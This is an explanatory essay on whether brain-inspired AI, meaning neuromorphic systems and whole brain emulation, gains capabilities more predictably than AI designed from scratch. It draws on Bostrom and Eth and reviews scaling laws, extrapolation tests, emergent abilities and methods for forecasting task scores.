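# Is brain-inspired AI more predictable in its capability growth than AI designed from scratch?

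## The claim and the three routes to human-level AI that it compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as people in most or all kinds of thinking. Researchers have proposed several ways of building it that differ in how much they take from the human brain. At one extreme, engineers ignore the brain and look for whatever design works. At the other, they would copy one person's brain into software in fine detail.

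Some writers on AI safety claim that AI modelled on the brain would gain abilities more predictably than AI designed without that model. People have long experience of what human minds do well, how they learn and where they go wrong, and that experience might carry over to a machine whose mind resembled a human one. Predictability matters because developers who know roughly what their next system will be able to do can test for those abilities and prepare safeguards before releasing it.

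### Three routes

Daniel Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, sorted the main paths to AGI into three. In de novo AI, or AI designed from scratch, programmers devise algorithms that yield intelligence. In neuromorphic AI, researchers study the human brain and copy certain key features of its architecture, so the result has some similarities to a brain but doesn't reproduce any particular one. In whole brain emulation, technicians scan a particular person's brain, turn the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. If that works, the software thinks much as the person did. Mixtures are also possible. Eth placed a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

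"Brain-inspired AI" covers both neuromorphic AI and emulation. In Eth's account, neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding of how the brain works, while emulation needs more detailed knowledge of it and probably more computing power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the emulation procedure in a September 2014 article for The Conversation. Technicians would freeze or vitrify a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Software would extract a map of the neural connections from the images, and engineers would combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough, so people could in principle build a working emulation without knowing how thought works.

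Eth also drew a J-shaped curve of expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Expected safety is middling for de novo AI, lowest for neuromorphic AI and highest for emulation. Greater similarity lowers expected safety because the brain is messy, which makes a system that resembles it harder to align with whatever values its builders choose. But a system that resembles a brain very closely also contains human values such as compassion, which raises expected safety towards the emulation end.

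Eth drew the curve to illustrate an argument and did not fit it to data. It plots safety rather than predictability, though the two overlap. For example, Eth expected psychology and psychiatry to help people screen an emulation for antisocial tendencies, and thought the brain's messiness and constraints might limit how quickly anyone could make an emulation more intelligent.

### Bostrom's case for emulations, and his doubts about it

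The claim about predictability is older than Eth's paper. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether emulation would be safer than other AI and listed three supposed advantages: people would understand the performance of emulations better, emulations would inherit human motives, and the takeoff from roughly human ability to something much greater would be slower.

Bostrom had reservations about each of these. An emulation might have to be a very faithful copy to inherit human motives, and humans can be selfish and cruel in any case. He also saw no clear reason to expect a slower takeoff, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that emulation might even arrive unusually abruptly.

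Bostrom found the point about performance more plausible, since people had abundant experience of the strengths and weaknesses of human intelligence and, when he wrote, none of human-level AI. But he replied that knowing what a digitised mind can do as it stands is different from knowing how it will respond when engineers alter it to make it cleverer. He added that engineers could carefully design an AI to be understandable, both as it stood and as it changed. An emulation may therefore be more predictable than a generic AI at a comparable stage of development, but Bostrom thought it unclear whether its changes would be easier to predict than those of an AI built by competent, safety-conscious programmers.

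The reply about altered minds is central because the claim is about capability growth. An emulation that nobody modifies can learn what its original could have learned. Better hardware can make it run faster, and more hardware allows more copies of it. These gains look fairly easy to foresee. Growth is harder to predict once someone changes the model itself, say by adding neurons or adjusting how connections strengthen, because experience with ordinary people then becomes a less useful guide. So Bostrom supports the view that we can predict what a given emulation can do now, but his doubts begin at roughly the point where its capabilities start to grow.

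Even the more modest advantage depends on the quality of the copy. Bostrom distinguished a high-fidelity emulation, which has the knowledge, skills and values of the original, from a distorted one, which can do most of the same intellectual work but has some markedly non-human dispositions. He also described a generic emulation, which, like an infant, lacks an adult's memories and skills but can learn most of what a person can. In The Conversation he wrote that a cruder, distorted form would probably arrive before the faithful one. The habits of the person scanned would be a much less reliable guide to the behavior of a distorted emulation.

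Neither author extends the advantage to neuromorphic AI. Bostrom expected it to be the least safe of the three, and Eth accepted the ranking. Bostrom worried that builders might combine pieces taken from biology into a working system without understanding why it works. Emulation has the same weakness, but a neuromorphic system would also lack human motives by default. In the article, he compared the neuromorphic route to passing an exam by copying a classmate's work, and preferred a mathematical approach that would force programmers to understand what they were making. The book adds that a system combining brain-derived and artificial techniques need not be recognisably brain-like.

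The broad claim about all brain-inspired AI therefore goes well beyond Bostrom and Eth. Their work supports only the narrower claim that a faithful, unmodified emulation might be easier to predict than a typical AI of similar general ability.

Later writers have broadened or changed the claim. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for what neuroscience could offer the field, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) suggest that lessons from the brain could lead to systems with "familiar human-like intelligence, which we have experience dealing with". They write that people could reason about detailed whole-brain simulations with the same intuitions they apply to humans, and that any failures might be more human-like. They present this as a possibility that still needs examination. They also point out that a copied brain could behave in unintended ways if the copy gets physical details wrong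 or receives different inputs, and that even identical twins can lead very different lives.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, proposed systems that reproduce human thought processes, in whatever kind of code works, rather than simulate neurons. The aim was to let builders predict the limits of the systems' capabilities and keep them within a roughly human range. Conjecture regarded brain emulations as "big black boxes". On this view, people who trust an emulation are trusting the copying process, because they cannot read the result. That seems right, and it means the argument for emulations rests on their resemblance to people. The forecaster uses that resemblance to predict what the copy will do, with little or no understanding of the mechanism, so the forecast is only as good as the resemblance.

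### What counts as de novo now

Eth's definition has programmers conceiving of the algorithms that yield intelligence. This fits today's leading systems badly. Their programmers design a network and a training procedure. Training then adjusts a vast number of connection strengths, the network's parameters, until the network fits a large body of data, and nobody writes down the resulting abilities beforehand. (Eth did have machine learning in view as one likely source of de novo AI, alongside more abstract designs.)

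The shift weakens one of Bostrom's replies. He compared emulations with an AI that careful engineers had made understandable, but most current AI isn't understandable in that way. Conjecture describes the prevailing method as applying more computing power to black boxes whose internal algorithms nobody has any insight into. That is too strong, since researchers have methods for interpreting parts of these networks. But trained networks do share the fault that Bostrom found in neuromorphic AI, which is that people can build one successfully without understanding it.

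They also blur the line between the two categories because they originally borrowed from the brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods, lists the main borrowed features: units that act as neurons, a nonlinear response in each unit, many layers, and adjustable weights that act as synapses, the junctions between neurons. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which draws on research into animal conditioning. Bostrom also counted neural networks as a brain-inspired technique. But *The brain as a blueprint* notes that standard networks learn by passing errors back through their layers in a biologically implausible way, and that they struggle to accumulate knowledge incrementally. *Creating Intelligence* (2026) argues that deep networks have increasingly diverged from biological constraints.

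A useful test of whether a system is neuromorphic is whether its designers used the brain as their template. Counting any debt to neuroscience would include almost all modern AI and leave almost nothing to compare it with. The transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, is de novo AI under this test. A network is neuromorphic when its designers deliberately add some principle of the brain that mainstream networks lack. The standard example is the spiking neural network, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses, as neurons do, instead of continuous values. Other designs change the learning rule so that each connection adjusts itself using only local information. Some systems will be borderline under any definition.

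Neuromorphic *hardware*, meaning chips that run spiking networks, is also a separate matter. *Technological developments*, a review of neuromorphic and robotic technology, gives power efficiency as a central reason for building these chips. Spiking networks can also run less efficiently on ordinary processors, so we can infer little from the chip about how a network's abilities will develop. Hardware and algorithms can also progress at different rates. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Brad Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories writes that brain-scale neuromorphic systems already exist, but that "true brain-inspired algorithms" are still to come, though soon.

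### Loss, compute and scaling laws

There is already a method for forecasting the capability growth of AI designed from scratch. Anyone who claims that brain-inspired AI is more predictable has to show that its capability growth can be forecast better than this.

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. *Loss* is their average error. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of 100% gives an error of 0 nats, and a probability of 8% gives about 2.5. *Model size* is the number of parameters. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

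A *scaling law* is a formula that ties these quantities together. Researchers fit it to many small, cheap training runs and then, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains, use it to forecast the loss of a much larger run before they pay for it. A widely used version is the Chinchilla law of 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defines *E* as the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its data became. The other two terms are the additional loss from limited model size, which shrinks as *N* grows, and from limited data, which shrinks as *D* grows.

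*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, lists the original constants as *E* = 1.693, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. For a model with one billion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.361 + 0.476, or 2.53 nats. The table repeats the calculation for models ten and a hundred times larger. Its last column uses constants from one of the replication's fits, in which *E* is 1.89.

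| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (operations) | Forecast loss, original constants | Forecast loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 2.11 | 2.15 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.90 | 2.00 |

Each step down the table costs a hundred times more compute, and with the original constants the first step buys about twice the improvement of the second. (The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The refit suggests 25.6.)

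The two sets of constants agree for the smallest model, but the gap between them widens with distance from the small runs and reaches a tenth of a nat for the largest model. Both curves are smooth, so smoothness alone does not make a forecast right. Parts of the refit are also uncertain, since the standard error on *B* is several times larger than the estimate.

Forecasting a model's loss is also different from forecasting its abilities. Conjecture holds that laws that predict loss reveal nothing about which capabilities will emerge. For example, a predicted loss of 2.00 nats does not directly show whether a model will be able to write a working program.

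## Choosing a measure of predictability

Because a forecast of loss leaves abilities open, "predictable growth" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can compare two kinds of AI on it. It covers at least four questions:

- Can developers extrapolate the loss of a larger system from smaller ones?
- Can they forecast its score on a given task?
- Will its ability profile, meaning its pattern of strengths and weaknesses, follow the human one?
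- Can anyone foresee when it will arrive, and how abruptly?

A system may do well on one of these and badly on another. Even a correct forecast of average ability can be wrong about a single task. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol for comparing language-model designs. In one of its runs, a billion-parameter model's average benchmark score rose from 27.9 to 46.3 after an extra stage of training on long documents, but its scores fell on three of the tests in that average.

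Checking an ability profile takes different data, such as a ranking of a hundred tasks by the share of people who can do them. A researcher might then see whether successive systems master the tasks in roughly that order. A pocket calculator would fail this test badly even though its behavior is entirely predictable, because it can multiply ten-digit numbers but can't follow a children's story.

When a system arrives depends on money and research progress as well as on the system itself. One measure of abruptness is how many years of progress at the earlier rate a jump equals. If the best score on some test had been rising by 2 points a year, a system that added 20 points at once would be a ten-year jump.

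The arguments for brain-inspired AI mostly concern its ability profile, including Bostrom's point about people's long experience with human minds and the hope of Mineault and colleagues for a familiar kind of intelligence. Scaling laws concern loss, so a good scaling law for transformers doesn't refute the claim that a brain-like system would have familiar strengths. A familiar profile also wouldn't make the system's loss easier to extrapolate. Researchers can ask all four questions about neuromorphic networks because these networks come in many sizes. The scanned brain determines the size of a whole brain emulation, so there is no obvious series of smaller versions from which to extrapolate.

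### Smooth curves and predictable ones

A smooth curve can still be hard to forecast. In an invented example, a design's loss follows either curve A, which is 1.5 + 2.5/*C*^0.20, or curve B, which is 1.0 + 3.0/*C*^0.15, where *C* is compute in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
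| 1,000,000 | 1.66 | 1.38 |

The curves differ by at most about 1.5% over the three small runs. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) found that changing only the random starting point of training can shift a language model's loss by up to 4%, so a developer with these three runs could not tell A from B. Yet the two forecasts for the largest system are 0.28 nats apart. With the original Chinchilla constants, that is more than the gain from increasing a model's size from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

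With real data too, the curve that fits best can fail to give the best forecast. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and drew five curves through its error rates, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40. The curves overlapped almost completely. An exponent of −0.24 fitted the data best, but −0.40 gave the best forecast of the error rate at one to two billion examples.

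A jump, on the other hand, can be easy to forecast. Suppose a task requires a system to hold 1,000 items in memory at once. Any system with fewer than 1,000 memory slots scores 0%, and any system with at least 1,000 scores 100%. Despite the jump, anyone who knows the requirement can forecast a system's score exactly from its number of memory slots. Real jumps are hard to forecast because forecasters seldom know the threshold beforehand.

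### Testing a forecast

A test of predictability has five steps, and their order matters.

1. Fix the metric before training anything. Researchers who choose afterwards can pick whichever measure turned out smoothest, and the scoring rule alone can make an emergent ability look gradual or sudden.
2. Fit the curve to small systems only.
3. Hold out larger systems and test the curve on them without adjusting its constants. Choshen and colleagues held out the largest model in each family. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used an easier test, fitting on the lower half of the range of data sizes and forecasting the upper half.
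4. Report the extrapolation error, usually as a percentage of the measured loss. *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* (2022) keeps this apart from goodness of fit, which only measures how closely a curve follows the points used to draw it. Because even good curves extrapolate with some inherent uncertainty, as *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues, a forecast should come with a range too.
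5. Compare the result with a naive forecast. Choshen and colleagues assumed that the large model would do no better than the best small one, and this was wrong by 18% on average. Scaling laws typically reached about 4% at best.

The last step, comparing a law's error with that of a naive forecast, is easy to skip, but it changes how accurate the law looks. Wang and colleagues fitted laws to two language-model designs, Qwen3.5 and OLMo3, using budgets of up to 10²⁰ operations. They then froze the constants and trained four models with two to ten times that budget. The laws predicted the models' loss with errors between 0.18% and 0.49%. Because loss changes slowly, a naive forecast would also have been close. Assuming that the larger test model of each design would match the smaller one would have given errors of only 3.4% for Qwen3.5 and 5.0% for OLMo3. The laws' errors for those two models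 were 0.31% and 0.49%, about a tenth of the naive errors.

That fraction is a better basis for comparing designs than the raw percentage, because a design whose loss barely improves with compute is easy to forecast, and that shouldn't count in its favor.

The held-out systems should also differ from the small ones in the same way that the system developers care about does. Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5 model on about 130 tokens per parameter, while the fitted runs at that size used about 10. Their frozen law overestimated the loss in every trial, by about 1% on average. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a forecast can cover.

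### Which curve to fit

Every extrapolation assumes a curve of some shape. The simplest is the pure power law, *L* = *A*/*C*ᵃ, which is a straight line on log-log axes. It predicts a loss close to zero for a large enough system. No model can predict text perfectly, so the law underestimates the loss at large scale even if it fits the small runs closely.

Adding a floor gives the more common form:

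$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{a}}$$

A power law with a floor works once systems reach the range where loss follows a power law, but it gives misleading predictions when the small systems used to fit it are still close to guessing. In a simulated classification problem, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that error first stays near the guessing level, then drops quickly, and only later follows a power law. The floored power law was accurate only when all the fitted points came from that last stage.

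It also misleads when the data lie far above the floor, because they then contain little information about *E*. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law to separate samples of 128 small training runs. The curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. This uncertainty about the floor can reverse a comparison between designs. The paper also compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. With a separate floor for each version, "post-norm" seemed to overtake "pre-norm" at sizes larger than any tested, but with a shared floor, "pre-norm" stayed ahead.

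(With two inputs, there is a further choice about how to combine them. The Chinchilla law simply adds its two terms. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raising that sum to a fitted power cut the error on larger held-out models from 5.17% to 0.70%.)

Task scores run from the guessing level to some maximum, so an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, suits them better:

$$S = g + \frac{1-g}{1+e^{-k(\log C - m)}}$$

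Here *g* is the score from guessing, *m* is the midpoint of the rise and *k* is its steepness. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a sigmoid with a floor to the smallest models in a family, then checks it against the accuracy of larger ones. This can fail if every small model scores close to *g*, because many combinations of *m* and *k* fit the same points. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports poor extrapolation in this situation, since models give useful information about the rate of improvement only once they leave the initial plateau. The formula above also assumes a top score of 100%, which may be unattainable on a test with faulty questions.

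The broken power law is more flexible. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws end to end. With a single break between two of them, the curve is:

$$y = a + \frac{b}{x^{c_0}\,\bigl[1+(x/d)^{1/f}\bigr]^{cf}}$$

Here *y* is the measure of performance, and *x* is the quantity that grows, such as compute or data. The slope changes by *c* at the break *d*, and the change is sharper when *f* is smaller. Each further break multiplies the denominator by a similar bracket with its own *c*, *d* and *f*. With no breaks, the formula reduces to a power law with the floor *a*. On a benchmark of scaling data, the formula gave the best extrapolation for 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the next-best form did so for 14% and 10%.

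With enough breaks, though, the formula can follow any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence. The formula can also miss a break beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp improvement at about 415 training examples. To forecast the rest of the curve, they needed some results from models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed results from about 415. They conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the data.

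*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula so that model size, data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate can all vary at once. Compared with simpler formulas, the extended version extrapolated best on 61% of image tasks and 89% of language tasks. The fitted points still had to lie close to each break. Better formulas help most with breaks already visible in the data, and a design with a hidden break will look predictable until it reaches that break.

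### Comparing two designs fairly

If a spiking network had a smaller error on this test than a transformer, a reader would want to know that the two were tested in similar ways before crediting the brain-inspired design.

The models being compared should use the same training data, validation text and tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). Repetitive text is easier to predict, and shorter tokens usually carry less information each, so either can lower a model's loss per token even if its design is no better. According to Lourie and colleagues, loss is a reasonable guide to ability only while the data stay fixed.

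Tuning probably matters more than people expect. It means choosing a training run's settings, called hyperparameters, by trial, such as how large a step the network takes at each update. Lourie and colleagues could see no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Small models were the most sensitive, with about 8% of random combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, against 28% at 134 million. Four random tries would therefore all fail to come close 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger. Poor tuning thus tends to raise the losses of small models, which makes the curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

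Researchers often train a new design with settings that suited an old one. Wang and colleagues allow this when two designs are similar, because it saves much compute, but it favors the older design when they differ. Tuning both designs equally may not be enough to make the comparison fair. Lourie and colleagues gave post-norm transformers about four times as many trials as pre-norm ones at the two smaller sizes, and post-norm was still harder to tune. A fair comparison would report the number of trials for each design and some evidence that the search came near the best settings.

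Forecasts for the two kinds of AI should span the same range of compute, because forecasting gets harder the further it extrapolates. For the OPT family of models, Choshen and colleagues borrowed part of the scaling law from other models and forecast the loss of the 175-billion-parameter version. The error was 37% when the largest fitted model had 8.7 billion parameters and 15% when it had 30 billion. If researchers test a brain-inspired network over a tenfold range and a transformer over a thousandfold range, the brain-inspired network will look more predictable than it is.

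Researchers also need to count parameters consistently. Some leave out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of a well-known disagreement about the best model size to this omission, combined with the use of small models. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) reports that, for one spiking language model, the exponent relating the best size to compute was 0.75, 0.62 or 0.56, depending on how parameters were counted. Lourie and colleagues got reasonable loss forecasts from all six counts they tried. So the choice of count may matter little for forecasting loss within one design but still create a false difference between two designs' exponents.

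Finally, each design needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a network's starting point, because with a single seed nobody can tell luck from a property of the design. Errors caused by luck in small runs also grow when a forecaster extrapolates to larger systems. If a forecaster fits a pure power law to two runs a factor of ten apart in size, and the larger run's loss is 1% too high by luck, the forecast for a system 10,000 times larger than that run will be about 5% too high.

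### Which results get published

Even careful tests can give a false picture if only some of them are published. Choshen and colleagues could draw on 485 published language models, and most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed study transformers. That record includes unfavorable results as well as good ones. Papers on brain-inspired networks usually promote a new design, which gives researchers a reason to report the sizes and tasks where it did well.

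Selective publication can have a large effect on measured predictability. Suppose forecast errors for some design are spread evenly between 0% and 10%, so the average is 5%. If researchers publish only the cases with errors below 4%, the published average is 2%, and the design looks two and a half times more predictable than it is, even if every paper is accurate.

Direct evidence of how strongly this affects brain-inspired networks is lacking, but there are signs of the general problem. Of the 51 papers in Li and colleagues' survey, 23 do not describe how the curves were fitted and 15 do not explain how parameters or compute were counted. Wang and colleagues write that public reports on leading language models rarely document which ideas the developers abandoned, or why.

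Selection affects the transformer record too. Choshen and colleagues concentrated on families whose largest model had more than 3 billion parameters, and developers seldom pay to train a model that large unless smaller versions have done well. Existing papers on either design are therefore a poor substitute for a study that trains both and records its forecasts beforehand. ArchSpace partly meets this standard by asking contributors to state their validation plan at the start and record their failed trials.

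## Setting the baseline: how well conventional AI can be forecast

Until someone runs such a study, the best baseline is the published record for conventional networks, most of which are transformers. Forecasters have predicted loss well, but their results on individual tasks have been uneven. The best-known measure of overall ability has kept growing at a roughly steady rate, although each measurement is very imprecise.

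### Loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's loss falls along a power law as developers increase its size, training data or compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the Chinchilla law and concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. This changed the advice on how to split compute between model size and training data, but both groups found that loss declined smoothly.

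That decline is still easy to forecast. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) write that loss extrapolates "with remarkable fidelity", although they argue for choosing between models by other means. In the tests described earlier, the lowest error from scaling laws was about 4% on the model families that Choshen and colleagues collected. Wang and colleagues' error was less than 0.5% when they extrapolated no more than tenfold beyond their fitted runs.

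Whether a 4% error is small depends on how much further the loss can fall. In the earlier Chinchilla table, going from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.21 nats. A 4% error on the smaller model is 0.08 nats, or about 40% of that improvement, while a 0.5% error is about 5% of it. Short-range forecasts are therefore precise enough to guide most decisions about a training run, but the error in a typical long-range forecast could be as large as a substantial part of the expected improvement.

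### Single tasks

A *downstream scaling law* tries to forecast a score on a particular task, often from the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow such a law. They went back to a 2024 project in which Samir Gadre and colleagues had trained language models on several bodies of text and scored them on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, scores improved smoothly along a simple curve as loss fell. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups:

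- **Inverse:** models with lower loss did worse.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores rose over part of the range and fell over another part.
- **Noisy:** scores improved, but with a lot of scatter.
- **Trendless:** scores had no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

Irregular scaling was easy to find in popular tests. The 46 tasks came from such tests, including BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a short description.

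The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose scores had a convenient shape, not the share that someone could have forecast. The real rate of successful forecasts could be higher, because a score that falls steadily is as easy to forecast as one that rises steadily, and an S-shaped curve can sometimes accommodate a breakthrough. It could also be lower, because a curve that fits all the available data may still extrapolate badly, as happened with the image classifier in the last section.

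Even when researchers measure every model's loss on the same validation text, the choice of that text can change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. They related each model's loss to its score on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. RedPajama seemed better when the validation set was C4, but C4 seemed better when the validation set was code in 100 programming languages. When they used HellaSwag scores instead, the two collections looked equally good with C4 as the validation set, and C4 looked much better with the code.

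Both comparisons used the same models and task scores, and only the measured loss differed. That difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose researchers train one model on each collection, and both score 50% on CoQA.

| Training text | CoQA score | Loss on web pages | Loss on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| RedPajama | 50% | 3.2 | 1.5 |

When loss is measured on web pages, the RedPajama model reaches 50% at a higher loss than the C4 model. A RedPajama model with a web loss of 3.0 should therefore score above 50%, so RedPajama looks like the better training text. When loss is measured on code, the C4 model reaches 50% at the higher loss, and the same reasoning favors C4. Something like this may explain the real result, since RedPajama contains source code and C4 contains very little. Training on code lowers a model's loss on code without necessarily helping it answer ordinary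 questions.

A curve that links loss to a task score therefore holds only for a particular validation set and mix of training text. A developer who changes the mix between the small runs and the large one can't rely on the curve.

Seemingly minor details of an experiment can also affect the trend. Gadre and colleagues and a 2025 project by Ian Magnusson and colleagues had ten tasks in common. When Lourie and colleagues measured both sets of models on the same validation text, they found clearly different trends on three of these tasks. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean curve in the Magnusson data but rose and fell in the Gadre data, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, improved in both, but the trends differed greatly in shape and scatter. BoolQ scores showed no trend in the Magnusson data only because those models covered too narrow a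 range of loss. This last case is the least worrying because testing a wider range of models fixes it.

The meta-analysis has limits that its authors acknowledge. It reuses data from two existing projects, which may share unnoticed biases, and its conclusion covers only current practice. Neural networks were notoriously difficult to train until researchers learned how to design and optimize them, and the authors think better methods might similarly make downstream forecasts reliable.

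### Sudden jumps and the scoring of tests

The breakthrough tasks were central to an earlier dispute. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which small models scored near chance and larger ones did much better, and called these emergent abilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) lists arithmetic, translation and reasoning among the cases. Nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

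Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method often produced the jump. Many tests give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a score can rise sharply while the underlying ability improves gradually. When the three researchers replotted the results with continuous measures, they got mostly smooth curves.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model must get every token right, and mistakes on different tokens are independent. The model's exact-match score is then its per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power. The last column repeats the calculation for a 50-token answer.

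| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score, 10 tokens | Exact-match score, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 19 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the score on ten-token answers rises by about 80. The model seems almost incapable of 50-token answers until the last row, so a researcher who looked only at that column would report an emergent ability.

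This explains many jumps, but it makes them only somewhat easier to forecast. Suppose a developer forecasts a per-token accuracy of 0.95 and the model reaches 0.96. For a ten-token answer, the forecast score is 0.60 and the actual score is 0.66. For a 50-token answer, the scores are 0.08 and 0.13, so a small error in the smooth measure becomes a large relative error in the score people care about.

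Some irregularities also remain when the metric changes. Exact-match scoring can't explain why performance on some tasks falls or changes direction with scale, because exact-match scores always rise with per-token accuracy. Lourie and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, note that some breakthroughs remain "stubbornly emergent" on other metrics.

*Grokking* is a well-studied candidate for a sudden jump in capability. Small networks learning modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, can fit their training examples almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly get the new ones right. By then the training loss has long been close to zero, so it can't be used to predict the jump. Hong and Hong describe a mathematical analysis by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which a two-layer network makes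 this jump even though each training step changes it only slightly, which places the jump in the network rather than in the scoring.

Hong and Hong's own experiment is weaker evidence. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to write in the style of Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length, variety and correctness of its words. These measures changed abruptly early in training, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so at least one of the measures is all-or-nothing in the way Schaeffer and colleagues criticized.

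Grokking and the Shakespeare experiment also concern abrupt changes during the training of one small network, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes. The evidence that training can produce real jumps is good, but it does not settle how many of the jumps between small and large language models were real.

### Better forecasts of task scores

*Hinted Scaling Laws* gives hints to small models that would otherwise all score near zero, which produces a usable trend in their scores. One version provides the first part of a worked solution before the model answers. Another provides the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third blends the model's choice of each token with that of a stronger "teacher" model that has access to the solution.

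Extra help raises scores in much the same way as extra compute, so researchers can fit one formula to both, using small models given varying amounts of help. They can then use the formula to predict how a large model would score without help.

The most detailed test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Delphi, a family of models trained with one recipe at twelve levels of compute. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9%. The teacher version forecast that score to within 3 percentage points, using only models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Those models scored at most 2%, so a forecast of no improvement would have been about 24 points too low.

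Across five model families and three benchmarks, hinting cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

These comparisons somewhat favor hinting, because the main results leave out families in which every model already scored above zero, where an ordinary curve has the most usable data. The error also depends heavily on luck in training. With one Delphi run at each level of compute instead of an average of several, the mean error of the teacher version rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. The method also needs a correct worked solution to every problem, and these will be harder to find for problems at the edge of what people can solve.

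Patel and colleagues run an expert's written solution through the model, instead of having it generate an answer, and record its prediction for each next token. For example, they record whether the expert's token was among the model's top choices and how uncertain the prediction was. Different statistics and ways of averaging them give 80 *proxy metrics*, which can reveal progress in a model that still fails every problem.

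They tried this on 18 models and six difficult reasoning tests, setting the weights using four tests at a time and checking the ranking on the other two. The weighted combination of proxies ranked the models with an average correlation of 0.81 with their true order, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. A single proxy chosen in the same way reached 0.54. Loss on ordinary web text reached only 0.36, so the quantity that developers forecast best was a poor guide to which model reasoned best. Checking the ranking on separate tests makes the result more convincing, although many of the models appeared in both steps.

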